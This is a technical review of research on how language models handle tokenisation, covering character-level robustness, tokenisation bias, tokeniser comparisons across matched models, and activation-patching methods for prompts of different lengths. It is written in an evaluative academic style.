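*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits whole questions, rather than single words, into characters. Zheng and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned models keep much of their accuracy on such input. Yang and colleagues asked whether the models work with the characters directly or first rebuild the usual tokens.

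They applied a version of the logit lens with the input embedding matrix, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and collected the top five tokens at every character position. If T is the set of canonical tokens in the question and P is the set of all tokens the lens shows at a given layer, the recovery score is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions.

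| Model | Accuracy, canonical tokens | Accuracy, characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

On three other tests, Gemma and Qwen lost 4 to 9 points and Llama lost more than 30. A token can count towards the score even if the lens shows it in the wrong place, but restricting the search to each token's own characters lowered the score only slightly.

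A high recovery score doesn't guarantee a robust model. Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. Timing may partly explain this, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more tokens early and lost less accuracy. Mistral-7B fits this explanation less well, because its recovery resembled that of Qwen2.5-7B but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the same as guessing among four options.

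To test whether the models use the recovered tokens, Yang and colleagues removed them from the residual stream. For a canonical token t, they changed the vector h at each of its characters to

h − ⟨h, w_t⟩ w_t

where w_t is the direction of token t in the output matrix. If w_t has length 1, this removes everything that h has in that direction and leaves the rest. They repeated the removal at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the end.

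Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama, removing the small group of tokens that the model recovers early caused much of the drop, while removing the larger group later had little effect. The model seems to need the word information early and to have passed it on by the later layers. It is less certain how much of the drop comes from losing the right word. Removing equally large components along the directions of unrelated words would show this.

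Attention between the characters of the same token was also necessary. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models, and blocking it from an early layer onward reduced their accuracy. In one example, Yang and colleagues blocked attention only among the characters of "France" in a question about its capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with a capital city but had largely lost the information about which country. This is better evidence than the fall in average accuracy, because a block that simply broke the model would also have disrupted its use of the rest of the question.

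### Does the MLP look words up?

These studies broadly agree that attention gathers the pieces first, but disagree about what the MLP does next. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word, building on work by Geva and colleagues that treats MLPs as memories. In such a memory, a unit recognises a pattern, the key, and adds an associated vector, the value. On that account, "po" and "or" together would match a key for "poor".

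Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP computes the word's representation continuously from its parts. They multiplied the output of Llama2-7B's layer 1 MLP at the last piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Average canonicity was 0.78 at α = 0, rose smoothly to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They conclude that the lack of a threshold or step rules out discrete retrieval.

The experiment can't rule out that the MLP retrieves a fixed vector, because α is applied after any retrieval. If the MLP looked up a fixed vector v for "poor", the residual stream would contain h + αv, and its similarity to the single-token vector would still change smoothly with α. Averaging over many words would also hide sudden jumps that occur at different values of α for different words.

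A more informative test would vary the MLP's input by blending the attention signals from "po" and "err" in small steps, and record the MLP's output at "or". A sudden switch from one word's vector to the other's would favour lookup, and a gradual change would favour composition. Lookup and composition may still differ only in degree, because an MLP unit can match its key weakly or strongly.

Other evidence counts against a lookup in a single layer. Removing the layer 0 MLP did about as much damage as removing the layer 1 MLP, and neither removal alone destroyed the word's representation. Several early MLPs contribute, whether or not each one retrieves something. Kaplan and colleagues' removal experiments don't settle the dispute, because both accounts predict their results.

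### Words without a single token

The main limit of Busigin and Pinter's method is that it works only on words that also exist as a single token. Canonicity has no reference vector for "autoregressive" in GPT-2, or for most technical terms, rare words and unusual names, which are the words that tokenisers split in ordinary use.

The failure rate for artificial splits isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for words the tokeniser normally splits, which could be higher or lower. A model has seen the canonical pieces of "autoregressive" together in training, so it may combine them more reliably than an artificial split of "shown" into "show" and "n". But it has also seen "autoregressive" less often than "shown", and may not have a well-formed representation of the whole word.

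Yang and colleagues' recovery score has a related gap because it counts canonical tokens. If the tokeniser normally splits a name into three pieces, the model gets full credit for recovering those pieces, even if it never combines them into a name. Kamoda and colleagues studied naturally split words such as " sapiens", but examined only the attention that could connect their pieces.

Canonicity can also miss correct representations, since a model might represent a split word with a vector that differs from the single token's and still continue the text sensibly. Even in the fifth of splits with the lowest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as with the single token in 24% of cases. For words with no single token, Busigin and Pinter say that researchers would need another reference vector or a test based on the model's behaviour.

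## Comparing models trained with different tokenisers

Retokenisation tests a finished model on tokens it rarely saw in training, so it can't show what the model would have learnt if those tokens had been its normal input. For example, if the tokeniser had no entry for " table", the model would have seen " ta" and "ble" together many times and might predict them well. To find out, researchers have to train new models.

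### How much probability a vocabulary entry adds

In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much more probability a model gives a string because the string is a single token. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model trains on one token each time the word appears. If not, it trains on two, "he" and "llo". The effect is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models would give "hello" in the same contexts.

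For a perfect model the effect is zero, because the true probability of a text doesn't depend on how a tokeniser cuts it. For an untrained model it is large. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, a string has a surprisal of 10.4 nats as one token and 20.7 as two. (A nat is the unit of surprisal in natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

Simple comparisons don't measure how giving a string its own token affects a trained model. Comparing "hello" with a word outside the vocabulary, such as "appoggiatura", mostly compares a common word with a rare one. Entering "hello" as one token and then as several in the same model doesn't help either, since the model was trained on only one of those versions. Training a new model for every string would cost too much.

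Because BPE adds entries one at a time, the vocabulary's size limit creates a natural experiment, which Lesci and colleagues used. Suppose " lantern" would be the 31,990th entry and " trellis" the 32,010th (an invented example). The two are about equally common in the tokeniser's training text, but with a limit of 32,000 only " lantern" becomes a token. If log-probability otherwise changes smoothly with rank, a sudden drop at 32,000 must come from being left out of the vocabulary. This method is called regression discontinuity, and it has four steps here:

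1. Build a vocabulary of 320,000 entries, record their order and keep only the first 32,000.
2. Train a language model with the smaller vocabulary.
3. For each candidate near the cut-off, calculate Y, the average log-probability of its characters over the contexts where it occurs in held-out text. For a string outside the vocabulary, this means adding the log-probabilities of its pieces.
4. Fit a line with a jump at the cut-off to a window of 5,000 candidates.

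The quantity to estimate is

ψ = (average Y just inside the cut-off) − (average Y just outside it)

and the fitted equation is

Y = α + β · rank / 1000 + ψ · W + error

where W is 1 for strings in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The slope β accounts for the gradual change with rank, which leaves the jump to ψ. Lesci and colleagues left out strings that sit inside longer entries, such as "he" when "hello" is also a token, because adding one of these entries affects the other.

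The main model had 57 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and was trained on MiniPile, a 6-gigabyte text collection. At the cut-off, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings outside it. The table gives these differences as probability ratios.

| Model size | Tokeniser | Effect in nats | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 million | BPE | 2.88 | 17.8 |
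| 57 million | WordPiece | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| 850 million | BPE | about 1 | about 2.7 |

The WordPiece algorithm favours pairs that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. The paper's abstract gives the largest effect as "up to 17 times", which matches the first row. But this figure is an average over strings, so the effect on a particular word can be larger or smaller.

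The effect dropped sharply in the first 2,000 training steps and then grew slowly, so the model became more dependent on its vocabulary as it improved. The effect was similar in the models with 340 million and 850 million parameters, and it did not shrink as training went on. With a vocabulary of 8,000, the effect was weaker, possibly because strings near that cut-off are more common and the model sees their pieces together more often. The estimates were stable once the window included at least 1,000 candidates on each side, and fitting curves instead of straight lines gave similar results.

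This is strong evidence that being in the vocabulary raises a string's probability, at least in small models of English, but weaker evidence about common words, which rank far above the cut-off. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the estimate may hold further from the cut-off because the fitted trend was nearly flat, though the weaker effect at 8,000 casts doubt on this. Researchers can't apply the method to most existing models, because developers rarely publish which entries would have been added to the vocabulary next.

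### Fourteen models with borrowed tokenisers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared whole tokenisers instead of single entries. They trained 14 models with the same architecture, based on Llama 3.2 1B, and gave each the tokeniser of a different existing model or project. The training text was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

The models also had matching starting values. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one list, treating entries with the same bytes as the same token, and drew one random starting vector for each token. Models whose tokenisers shared the token " doctor" therefore started with the same embedding for it. The other layers started with identical values too.

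Their test has 40 simple questions, such as the capital of France, in each of the five languages, plus smaller sets on mathematics and science. Most of the models answered each original question correctly. Native speakers then altered the questions in realistic ways. They added typing errors, replaced the Turkish "ş" with "s", wrote Chinese in Latin letters, and swapped ordinary letters for Unicode styles such as "Ⓟⓨⓣⓗⓞⓝ". The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

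drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

The table gives six of the results. TokenMonster chooses tokens by looking ahead in the text, and ByT5 uses single bytes.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary size | Accuracy on original questions | Average drop | Drop with Unicode styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 76% | 17% | 51% |
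| ByT5 | 259 | 80% | 22% | 53% |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 86% | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 84% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 87% | 26% | 59% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 85% | 27% | 54% |

XGLM's result has the clearest explanation. Its tokeniser converts styled characters to ordinary letters before splitting the text, so the model never receives the styles as input, but this also means it can't write them. Without the Unicode tests, XGLM and Llama 3.2 both have an average drop of about 23%, so this step accounts for XGLM's whole advantage.

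Altıntaş and colleagues call TokenMonster the most robust tokeniser, and speculate that this is because it gives variants such as "hello" and " hello" the same token. But the model trained with it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions, and measuring robustness by relative drop favours models that start lower. Multiplying the averages suggests that the TokenMonster model answered about 63% of the altered questions correctly and the Llama 3.2 model about 64%, so its smaller drop did not make it better at reading altered text.

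Altıntaş and colleagues applied the byte-level conversion described earlier to the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser, and this test has the same problem. The average drop shrank from 26% to 17%, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%.

### What the matched models can attribute to the tokeniser

The 14 models in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) still differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, as well as in how they split text. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 for XGLM. A larger vocabulary also needs larger embedding and output tables, and the paper reports that this alone makes the models' total size range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

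To check whether the amount of training text affected the results, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four more models on identical text. Their average drop was 24%, close to the main experiment's, so the overall sensitivity to altered text doesn't come from unequal training data. The ranking of the tokenisers was less stable. Comma's tokeniser had a smaller drop than Llama 3.2's in the main experiment (22% and 26%), but a slightly larger one in the repeat (24% and 23%). For science notation, the drop for Qwen 3's tokeniser rose from 29% to 48%. With so few original questions, differences of a few points between tokenisers, or larger ones within a single category, are weak evidence about the tokenisers themselves.

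The design also can't show which property of a tokeniser matters, because the 14 tokenisers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm, training text and handling of numbers and spaces all at once. Lopardo and colleagues looked for such a property across 159 models in three matched collections, including TokSuite. They calculated 29 measures of each tokeniser, such as the number of tokens per word and how well token boundaries match meaningful parts of words. None reliably predicted accuracy across tasks, languages and collections, and the strongest overall correlation was 0.27. Combining two measures helped little.

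In TokSuite, the choice of tokeniser affected overall accuracy, and average scores on standard tests differed by 4.5 percentage points between the best and worst models. Vocabulary size doesn't fully explain the gap, since the XGLM, BLOOM and Gemma 2 tokenisers all have about 256,000 entries but rank far apart.

### Probability differences that don't reflect knowledge

These experiments change how researchers should interpret log-probabilities from a single model. Suppose a small model gives one town's name a surprisal 3 nats higher than another's, and the first name is two tokens while the second is one. Lesci and colleagues' result suggests that the vocabulary alone could produce a gap of that size, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learnt less about the first town.

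Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens, but it still depends on the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token equal probability. For two published tokenisers with vocabularies of 200,000, the scores on the same English text differed by 0.88 bits per byte. A lower score therefore doesn't show how much of a model's advantage came from training.

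Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain why a model can gain probability without giving better answers. On a multiple-choice question where each option is a fixed string, the surprisal of the correct answer has two parts:

−log P(correct answer) = −log P(any listed option) − log P(correct answer | any listed option)

Accuracy depends only on the second part, how the model divides its probability among the listed options. Suppose two models each assign the correct answer 60% of their total probability on those options. If that total is 0.001 in one model and 0.004 in the other, the surprisal of the correct answer differs by 2 bits, but both models choose it.

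In 49 trained models from TokSuite and Meister's collection, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the first part. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared bits per byte with test scores in 85 of Meister's models, which had the same layers and were trained on the same documents. Models with lower bits per byte tended to score slightly better in school mathematics (correlation −0.30), but bits per byte had no relation to scores on a grammar test (+0.02).

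It is therefore safer to test what two models know by comparing the correct answer with plausible alternatives inside each model, provided the model's tokeniser splits them similarly.

### Larger models

The two main experiments differ in how much the tokeniser's effects shrink as models grow. The effect of vocabulary membership fell from 2.88 nats at 57 million parameters to about 1 at 850 million. In TokSuite, models with Llama 3.2's tokeniser had an average drop of 26% at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. Most of that improvement was on noisy text, such as text with typing errors.

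These results are compatible because they measure different things. A model could learn to predict split words well and still fail on styled letters it has hardly seen. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size does. But they trained larger models with only one tokeniser, so they can't say whether the differences between tokenisers shrink with scale. The commercial-scale models they tested were only modestly more robust, but those models also differ in training data and architecture.

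### Circuits and features

All these comparisons use the models' outputs. No published study from 2026 appears to compare circuits or features across models matched in this way. Two models could give similar answers through different internal steps, or use the same steps at different layers.

The closest evidence comes from Dang and colleagues' 2025 study of mT5, which uses subword tokens, and ByT5, which uses bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues report that the two models share their architecture and training data, and that ByT5 takes more layers to encode information about word structure. This fits the finding that words split into more pieces take more layers to combine, but the study covers only one pair of models.

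Comparing features is difficult even when the tokenisers match. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, notes that sparse autoencoder features are specific to each model, so feature 500 in one has no built-in counterpart in another. TokSuite's shared starting values don't solve this, because training can move the same token's vector in a different direction in each model.

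The TokSuite models would still suit a simpler test that doesn't require matching features. Researchers could choose words that one tokeniser splits and another keeps whole, then find the first layer at which each model can use a word's meaning, for example to answer a question about it. If this layer were later in the model that splits the words, and the two models showed no such difference on words that both tokenisers keep whole, that would link the delay to the split.

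## Patching activations between prompts of different length

Activation patching, the method behind the earlier results on split words, can also show which parts of a model produce an answer. Researchers run a model on two prompts with different answers, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. Each copied activation has to go to a particular token position, so researchers need a rule for matching positions between the two prompts.

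### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. In the clean run, the model receives the first prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the changed run, the model receives the second prompt, for which the right answer is "Rome".
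3. In the patched run, the model receives the second prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched run moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation affects the answer. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where the model uses the information that distinguishes the prompts.

The usual score is the logit difference:

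LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

By the softmax formula, this equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means no change from the changed run and 1 means full recovery of the clean result:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_changed) / (LD_clean − LD_changed)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the changed run and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is then 3.5 / 7 = 0.5.

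The logit difference does not change when a component raises both answers equally, such as a head that makes every city more likely. It can also help detect components that work against the right answer, which can be missed when measuring only that answer's probability. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the clean prompt's right answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the changed run. No patch could lower it by more than 0.03, so measuring probability failed to detect a head that suppresses the right answer.

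Tokenisation also restricts which answers this score can compare. The score uses logits at one position, so the two answers must have different first tokens. If both began with the same token, the difference would be zero in every run.

### One extra subword

Suppose a tokeniser encodes " Paris" as one token but splits " Tallinn" into " Tall" and "inn". A researcher wants to find where the model computes the country in "The city of Paris lies in" and "The city of Tallinn lies in".

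| Position | Clean prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The" | "The" |
| 2 | " city" | " city" |
| 3 | " of" | " of" |
| 4 | " Paris" | " Tall" |
| 5 | " lies" | "inn" |
| 6 | " in" | " lies" |
| 7 | – | " in" |

A patch at position 5 replaces the activation at the end of the city's name with the activation for a verb. A patch at position 6 replaces the activation at " lies" with the one from the end of the clean prompt. Both vectors have the right size, so the software reports no error, and the resulting map looks normal.

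Patching the last token's activation after the final layer is a quick test for this mistake. The model computes its prediction from that vector, so copying it to the correct position must give an effect of exactly 1. Copying it to position 6 in the example gives an effect of 0, because no later layer can carry the information to position 7.

Patches at positions 1 to 3 have no effect here either, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and causal attention prevents later tokens from changing earlier activations. A non-zero score there would point to a bug. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found scores of exactly zero at the 17 positions before the first difference, in 75 runs across five models.

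Padding the shorter prompt makes the lengths equal but doesn't by itself align the words. With a padding token at the end of the Paris prompt, " lies" is still at position 5. With one at the start, " Paris" lines up with "inn" and the words after it match, but "The city of" no longer does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses padding to patch between a prompt and the model's own reply, which have no natural word-by-word match.

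### Fixed templates and single-token names

Researchers can avoid the problem by building prompts with the same number of tokens. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes prompts in which one person gives something to another. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. They wrote 15 templates and filled them with single-token names, places and items. Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

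Changing the names never changes the length of a prompt, but the templates differ, so position 5 can be a verb in one and a conjunction in another. Wang and colleagues sometimes replaced an activation with its average over many prompts to remove what it contributes. They calculated each average within a single template, because averaging over all 15 templates would have mixed tokens with different grammatical roles.

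This design excludes every name that the tokeniser splits, including most rare names and many foreign ones. The resulting circuit, a set of 26 attention heads, can't show how the model would combine the tokens of a split name before using it.

A template also depends on the tokeniser it was built for. The Greater-Than task, built for GPT-2, has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with two digits above 41. GPT-2's tokeniser splits each year in the task into two two-digit tokens, but Llama 3's splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. For Llama 3, the prompt therefore stops inside what would normally be a token, as in the " pipe" and "line" example. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% accuracy for GPT-2 and 0.0% for Llama-3-8B, which mostly continued with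 spaces. The paper suggests that Llama's training data never had one two-digit token following another in a year. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama can't compare years.

### Equal-length replacements

Equal-length replacement can be used for words of several tokens if the substitute has the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 this way. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, still used this method. It compared each real name with three altered versions and kept only sets in which all the names had the same number of tokens, and so did all the full prompts. After a further filter for a measurable effect, 168 sets remained.

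The filter excludes pairs like Paris and Tallinn in the example above. It has to be repeated for every tokeniser, so two models may have different test sets. Equal token counts also don't guarantee that tokens at the same position play the same role, because the first piece of a split word can line up with a complete word.

### Noise instead of a second prompt

Another option is to add random noise to the subject's token embeddings instead of replacing its words. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does this for every token in the subject, for example "The Space Needle", and then restores one clean activation at a time. Both runs have the same tokens, so the positions always match.

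Zhang and Nanda found that activation patching can give different results depending on whether the prompt is corrupted with noise or by replacing tokens. When they patched MLP outputs for factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

They suspect that noise creates inputs unlike anything in training and disrupts parts of the model unrelated to the subject. In the indirect-object task, the heads that copy the right name to the output normally give it 58% of their attention. After a replacement, these heads attended to the other name in the same way. After noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21% of their attention. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention gave a normalised logit difference of 1.04 after a replacement but 0.49 after noise.

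Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible and adding noise when no suitable words of equal length exist. Researchers who study rare or foreign names will often have to use noise, and should be cautious about the height of the peaks.

### Named roles

Prompts of different lengths can still share a few recognisable words. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues defined five roles, each filled by one token:

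| Role | Token in the example |
|---|---|
| IO, the indirect object | " Mary" |
| S1, the first mention of the subject | the first " John" |
| S1+1, the token after S1 | " went" |
| S2, the second mention | the second " John" |
| END, the last token | " to" |

Patching by role copies the activation at S2 in one prompt to S2 in the other, even when S2 falls at different positions. Researchers can average results over all the templates because a role keeps its meaning when its position changes.

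The researcher has to choose the roles in advance, so this method can miss information stored at other positions. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) put trained vectors in front of logic problems to change a model's answers, then copied in activations from runs without them. The vectors take up m positions, so token i in the original run corresponds to position i + m in the run with the vectors. In one group of 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying all the prompt tokens at one layer reversed 79% of the change. Copying only the answer position reversed about 1%, and copying only the logic problem reversed almost nothing. A study limited to these two roles would have missed most of the effect, which may depend on tokens in the instruction or on several groups of tokens together.

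Activations from tokens that play the same role in two prompts may still differ because the tokens are at different positions. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its input, so an activation copied from position 5 to position 6 can still contain information about position 5. Models with RoPE rotate the queries and keys computed from a copied residual stream vector to match its new position, but the vector may already contain distance-dependent information from earlier layers. Copying an activation between two runs on the same sentence, one with neutral words added in front, would show how much the shift alone matters.

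### The last token of the subject

When a subject spans several tokens, researchers often patch only the last one, where the model first has access to the complete name.

The main evidence for this choice comes from Meng and colleagues, who tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts that it completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single position and layer had its largest early effect at the last subject token, where a patch at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. For "NTFS", which the tokeniser breaks into letters, the effect was also strongest at the final letter.

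For some names, one word mattered most. In "Windows Media Player", the first word was decisive for naming the manufacturer. In "Mitsubishi Electric", restoring "Mitsubishi" recovered the headquarters, whereas restoring "Electric" had a slightly negative effect. In "Madame de Montesson", the most important word was "Madame". In these cases part of the name is enough to suggest the answer, so the model may be able to answer without the whole name.

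The choice of score also affects how important the last token looks. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| How they changed the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token. Long names have several middle tokens but only one last token, so these totals don't show that any single middle token matters more.

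Newer studies support the last token as a default, but not as the only position to test. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early peak at the last subject token in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In *What's in a Name?*, the largest effect within the drug name for the medical model Meditron3 was at the last token (0.176), but the token before it also had an effect (0.086). The last token of the whole prompt had a larger effect (0.273), in a much later layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) allows a name's whole range of tokens to count as one patching position. This avoids choosing a token, but copying one-to-one between two names still requires them to have the same number of tokens.

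### What goes wrong when scores are summed over positions

Automatic circuit discovery scores every connection between a model's components and keeps the most important ones. These connections are called edges. For the indirect-object task, counting each position separately gives an average of about 590,000 edges in the smallest GPT-2 and 26 million in Llama-3-8B, far too many to patch one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates each effect from gradients instead. For an edge from component u to component v,

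g(e) ≈ (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the output of u on the original prompt, z*_u is its output on the other prompt, and ∇_v M is the rate at which the score M, usually the logit difference, changes with the input to v.

The usual version adds up each edge's scores over all positions, which seems to remove the need for alignment. Haklay and colleagues identify two errors that this causes:

- **Cancellation.** An edge that scores +5 at one position and −4 at another has a sum of 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at a single position.
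- **Overestimation.** An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 12 positions has a sum of 6, so it ranks above an edge that scores 5 at the one position that matters.

To measure cancellation in the smallest GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, they ranked the edges twice, once letting scores with opposite signs cancel within a prompt and once not. To measure overestimation, they compared each edge's summed absolute scores with its largest absolute score. The table gives the share of top-ranked edges that differed. The controls use the same ranking method on different subsets of the data.

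| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

The choice of summing method changes which edges look important, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking is right. Overestimation is especially hard to judge, because many small effects can add up to a real contribution.

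*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured cancellation separately in five models. Adding signed scores over positions removed 7–13% of their total absolute size. The last position held 64–74% of that total, which leaves less room for cancellation than in a task with effects spread over the prompt. The 7–13% is a different quantity from the 17.1%, since a small overall loss can still change the order of the top edges.

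### Scoring keys, queries and values separately

The gradient formula works when both ends of an edge are at the same position. Attention connects different positions, so Haklay and colleagues added a way to score those connections. For a head at position t that reads from an earlier position t′, they replace one vector at a time with its value from the other prompt:

- Replacing the value vector at t′ changes what the head copies, but leaves its attention weights alone.
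- Replacing the key at t′ changes how strongly the head attends to that position.
- Replacing the query at t changes the same attention score from the reading side. They use the new query only for the score with t′ and keep the original for all other positions.

A change to one attention score also shifts the head's other weights. After each replacement, they recalculate the head's output and estimate the effect as

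g(e) ≈ (z*_head − z_head) · ∇M

where the gradient is with respect to the head's output. The method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), can therefore include a head at one position and leave it out at another.

PEAP was first tested on the Greater-Than task, whose prompts all have the same length. Circuits were scored on hard faithfulness, which is how often a circuit's top prediction matches the full model's when every edge outside the circuit is switched off. Position-aware circuits scored as well as ordinary ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this gap arises because ordinary circuits must include a chosen edge at every position.

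### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

To combine scores from prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and call the list of labels a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be labelled Subject. In another prompt, "Black Plague" could have the same label, however many tokens it has. Every token must belong to exactly one span, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt.

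The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores of all the token edges it covers, averaged over the prompts:

g_S(e) = (1 / |D|) Σ_x Σ_e′ g_x(e′)

The first sum runs over the prompts x in the dataset D, and the second runs over the token edges e′ that connect the same components in the same two spans. For an attention edge from "lasted" to "war", there is one term of each kind (key, query or value). If "Black Plague" is two tokens, there are two of each.

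They build a circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the connecting edge with the largest absolute score. To test it on a real prompt, they convert each span edge back into all its token edges.

Writing schemas by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, so they automated the process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. The language model receives three groups of five prompts and proposes a schema for each group.
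2. It sees all 15 prompts and the three proposals, and combines them into one schema.
3. It tries to apply the schema to each prompt, with up to three attempts. A program checks that every token has one label and that the spans are in order. If 20% or more of the prompts fail, the process starts again.
4. It applies the final schema to the whole dataset, one prompt at a time. The researchers accept a run if at least 90% of the results are valid.

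In a second version, the language model's input also marks which tokens are important to the model under study. A token's importance is the norm of the elementwise product of its embedding and the gradient of M. A softmax normalises these scores over the prompt's n tokens, and tokens that score above 1/n are marked. Tokens that are often marked should get their own span.

For GPT-2 on one version of the indirect-object task, the share of prompts with valid results varied across three runs without the importance marks (48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8%). The researchers chose the best of three runs for each setting, which gave valid results for at least 92.4% of prompts in every setting. In those runs, 81.5–100% of the span labels agreed with a human's. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the validity threshold. All three are older models, so newer ones may well apply schemas more reliably.

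### How faithful the circuits were

Haklay and colleagues tested circuits from human and automatic schemas on three tasks, using 500 prompts to find the circuits and 500 to evaluate them. In every task, the position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits did. Automatic schemas with importance marks generally did about as well as the human ones.

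The Greater-Than task shows why the marks can help. The human schema and the automatic schema with marks both separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two. Without marks, the language model put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful. The comparison depends on the last two digits, so combining them with the first two hides a useful distinction.

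For Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object task, the main text reports slightly better results from the automatic schemas than from the human one, but the detailed results describe no significant difference. The safer conclusion is that a language model can replace the human work on this task, though not necessarily improve on it.

The third task, Winobias, tests gender bias. One prompt is "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about whom "she" refers to, which is the doctor. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts for which Llama-3-8B gave the stereotypical wrong answer. Many small circuits gave the right answer, and larger ones moved towards the biased answer. The right answers count as failures under hard faithfulness, because a circuit is meant to reproduce the full model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that some components may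 support both answers.

These tests provide little evidence about words split into several tokens. The names in the original indirect-object prompts are single tokens for GPT-2, the professions in Winobias are single tokens, and the Greater-Than prompts have equal lengths. Most of the variation in length comes from longer phrases such as "went to the store". "Black Plague" is only an illustration, so the experiments don't establish that schemas handle one-token and three-token subjects equally well.

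### Limits of schemas

Spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, because information can only move from earlier tokens to later ones. The indirect-object prompts break this rule because some begin "When Mary and John" and others "When John and Mary", which swaps the indirect object and the subject. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to treat them as two datasets with separate schemas. Putting both names in one span would allow a single schema, but it would hide which name an edge reads from, which is what the task is meant to reveal. The order of spans varies far more in ordinary writing.

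There is also no standard for a correct schema. A program can check that the labels are in order, and a person can check that they fit the words, but which divisions are useful depends on the model. Researchers could choose the schema that gives the smallest faithful circuit. They would then need new prompts for the final test, because if they try many schemas, some will do well by chance.

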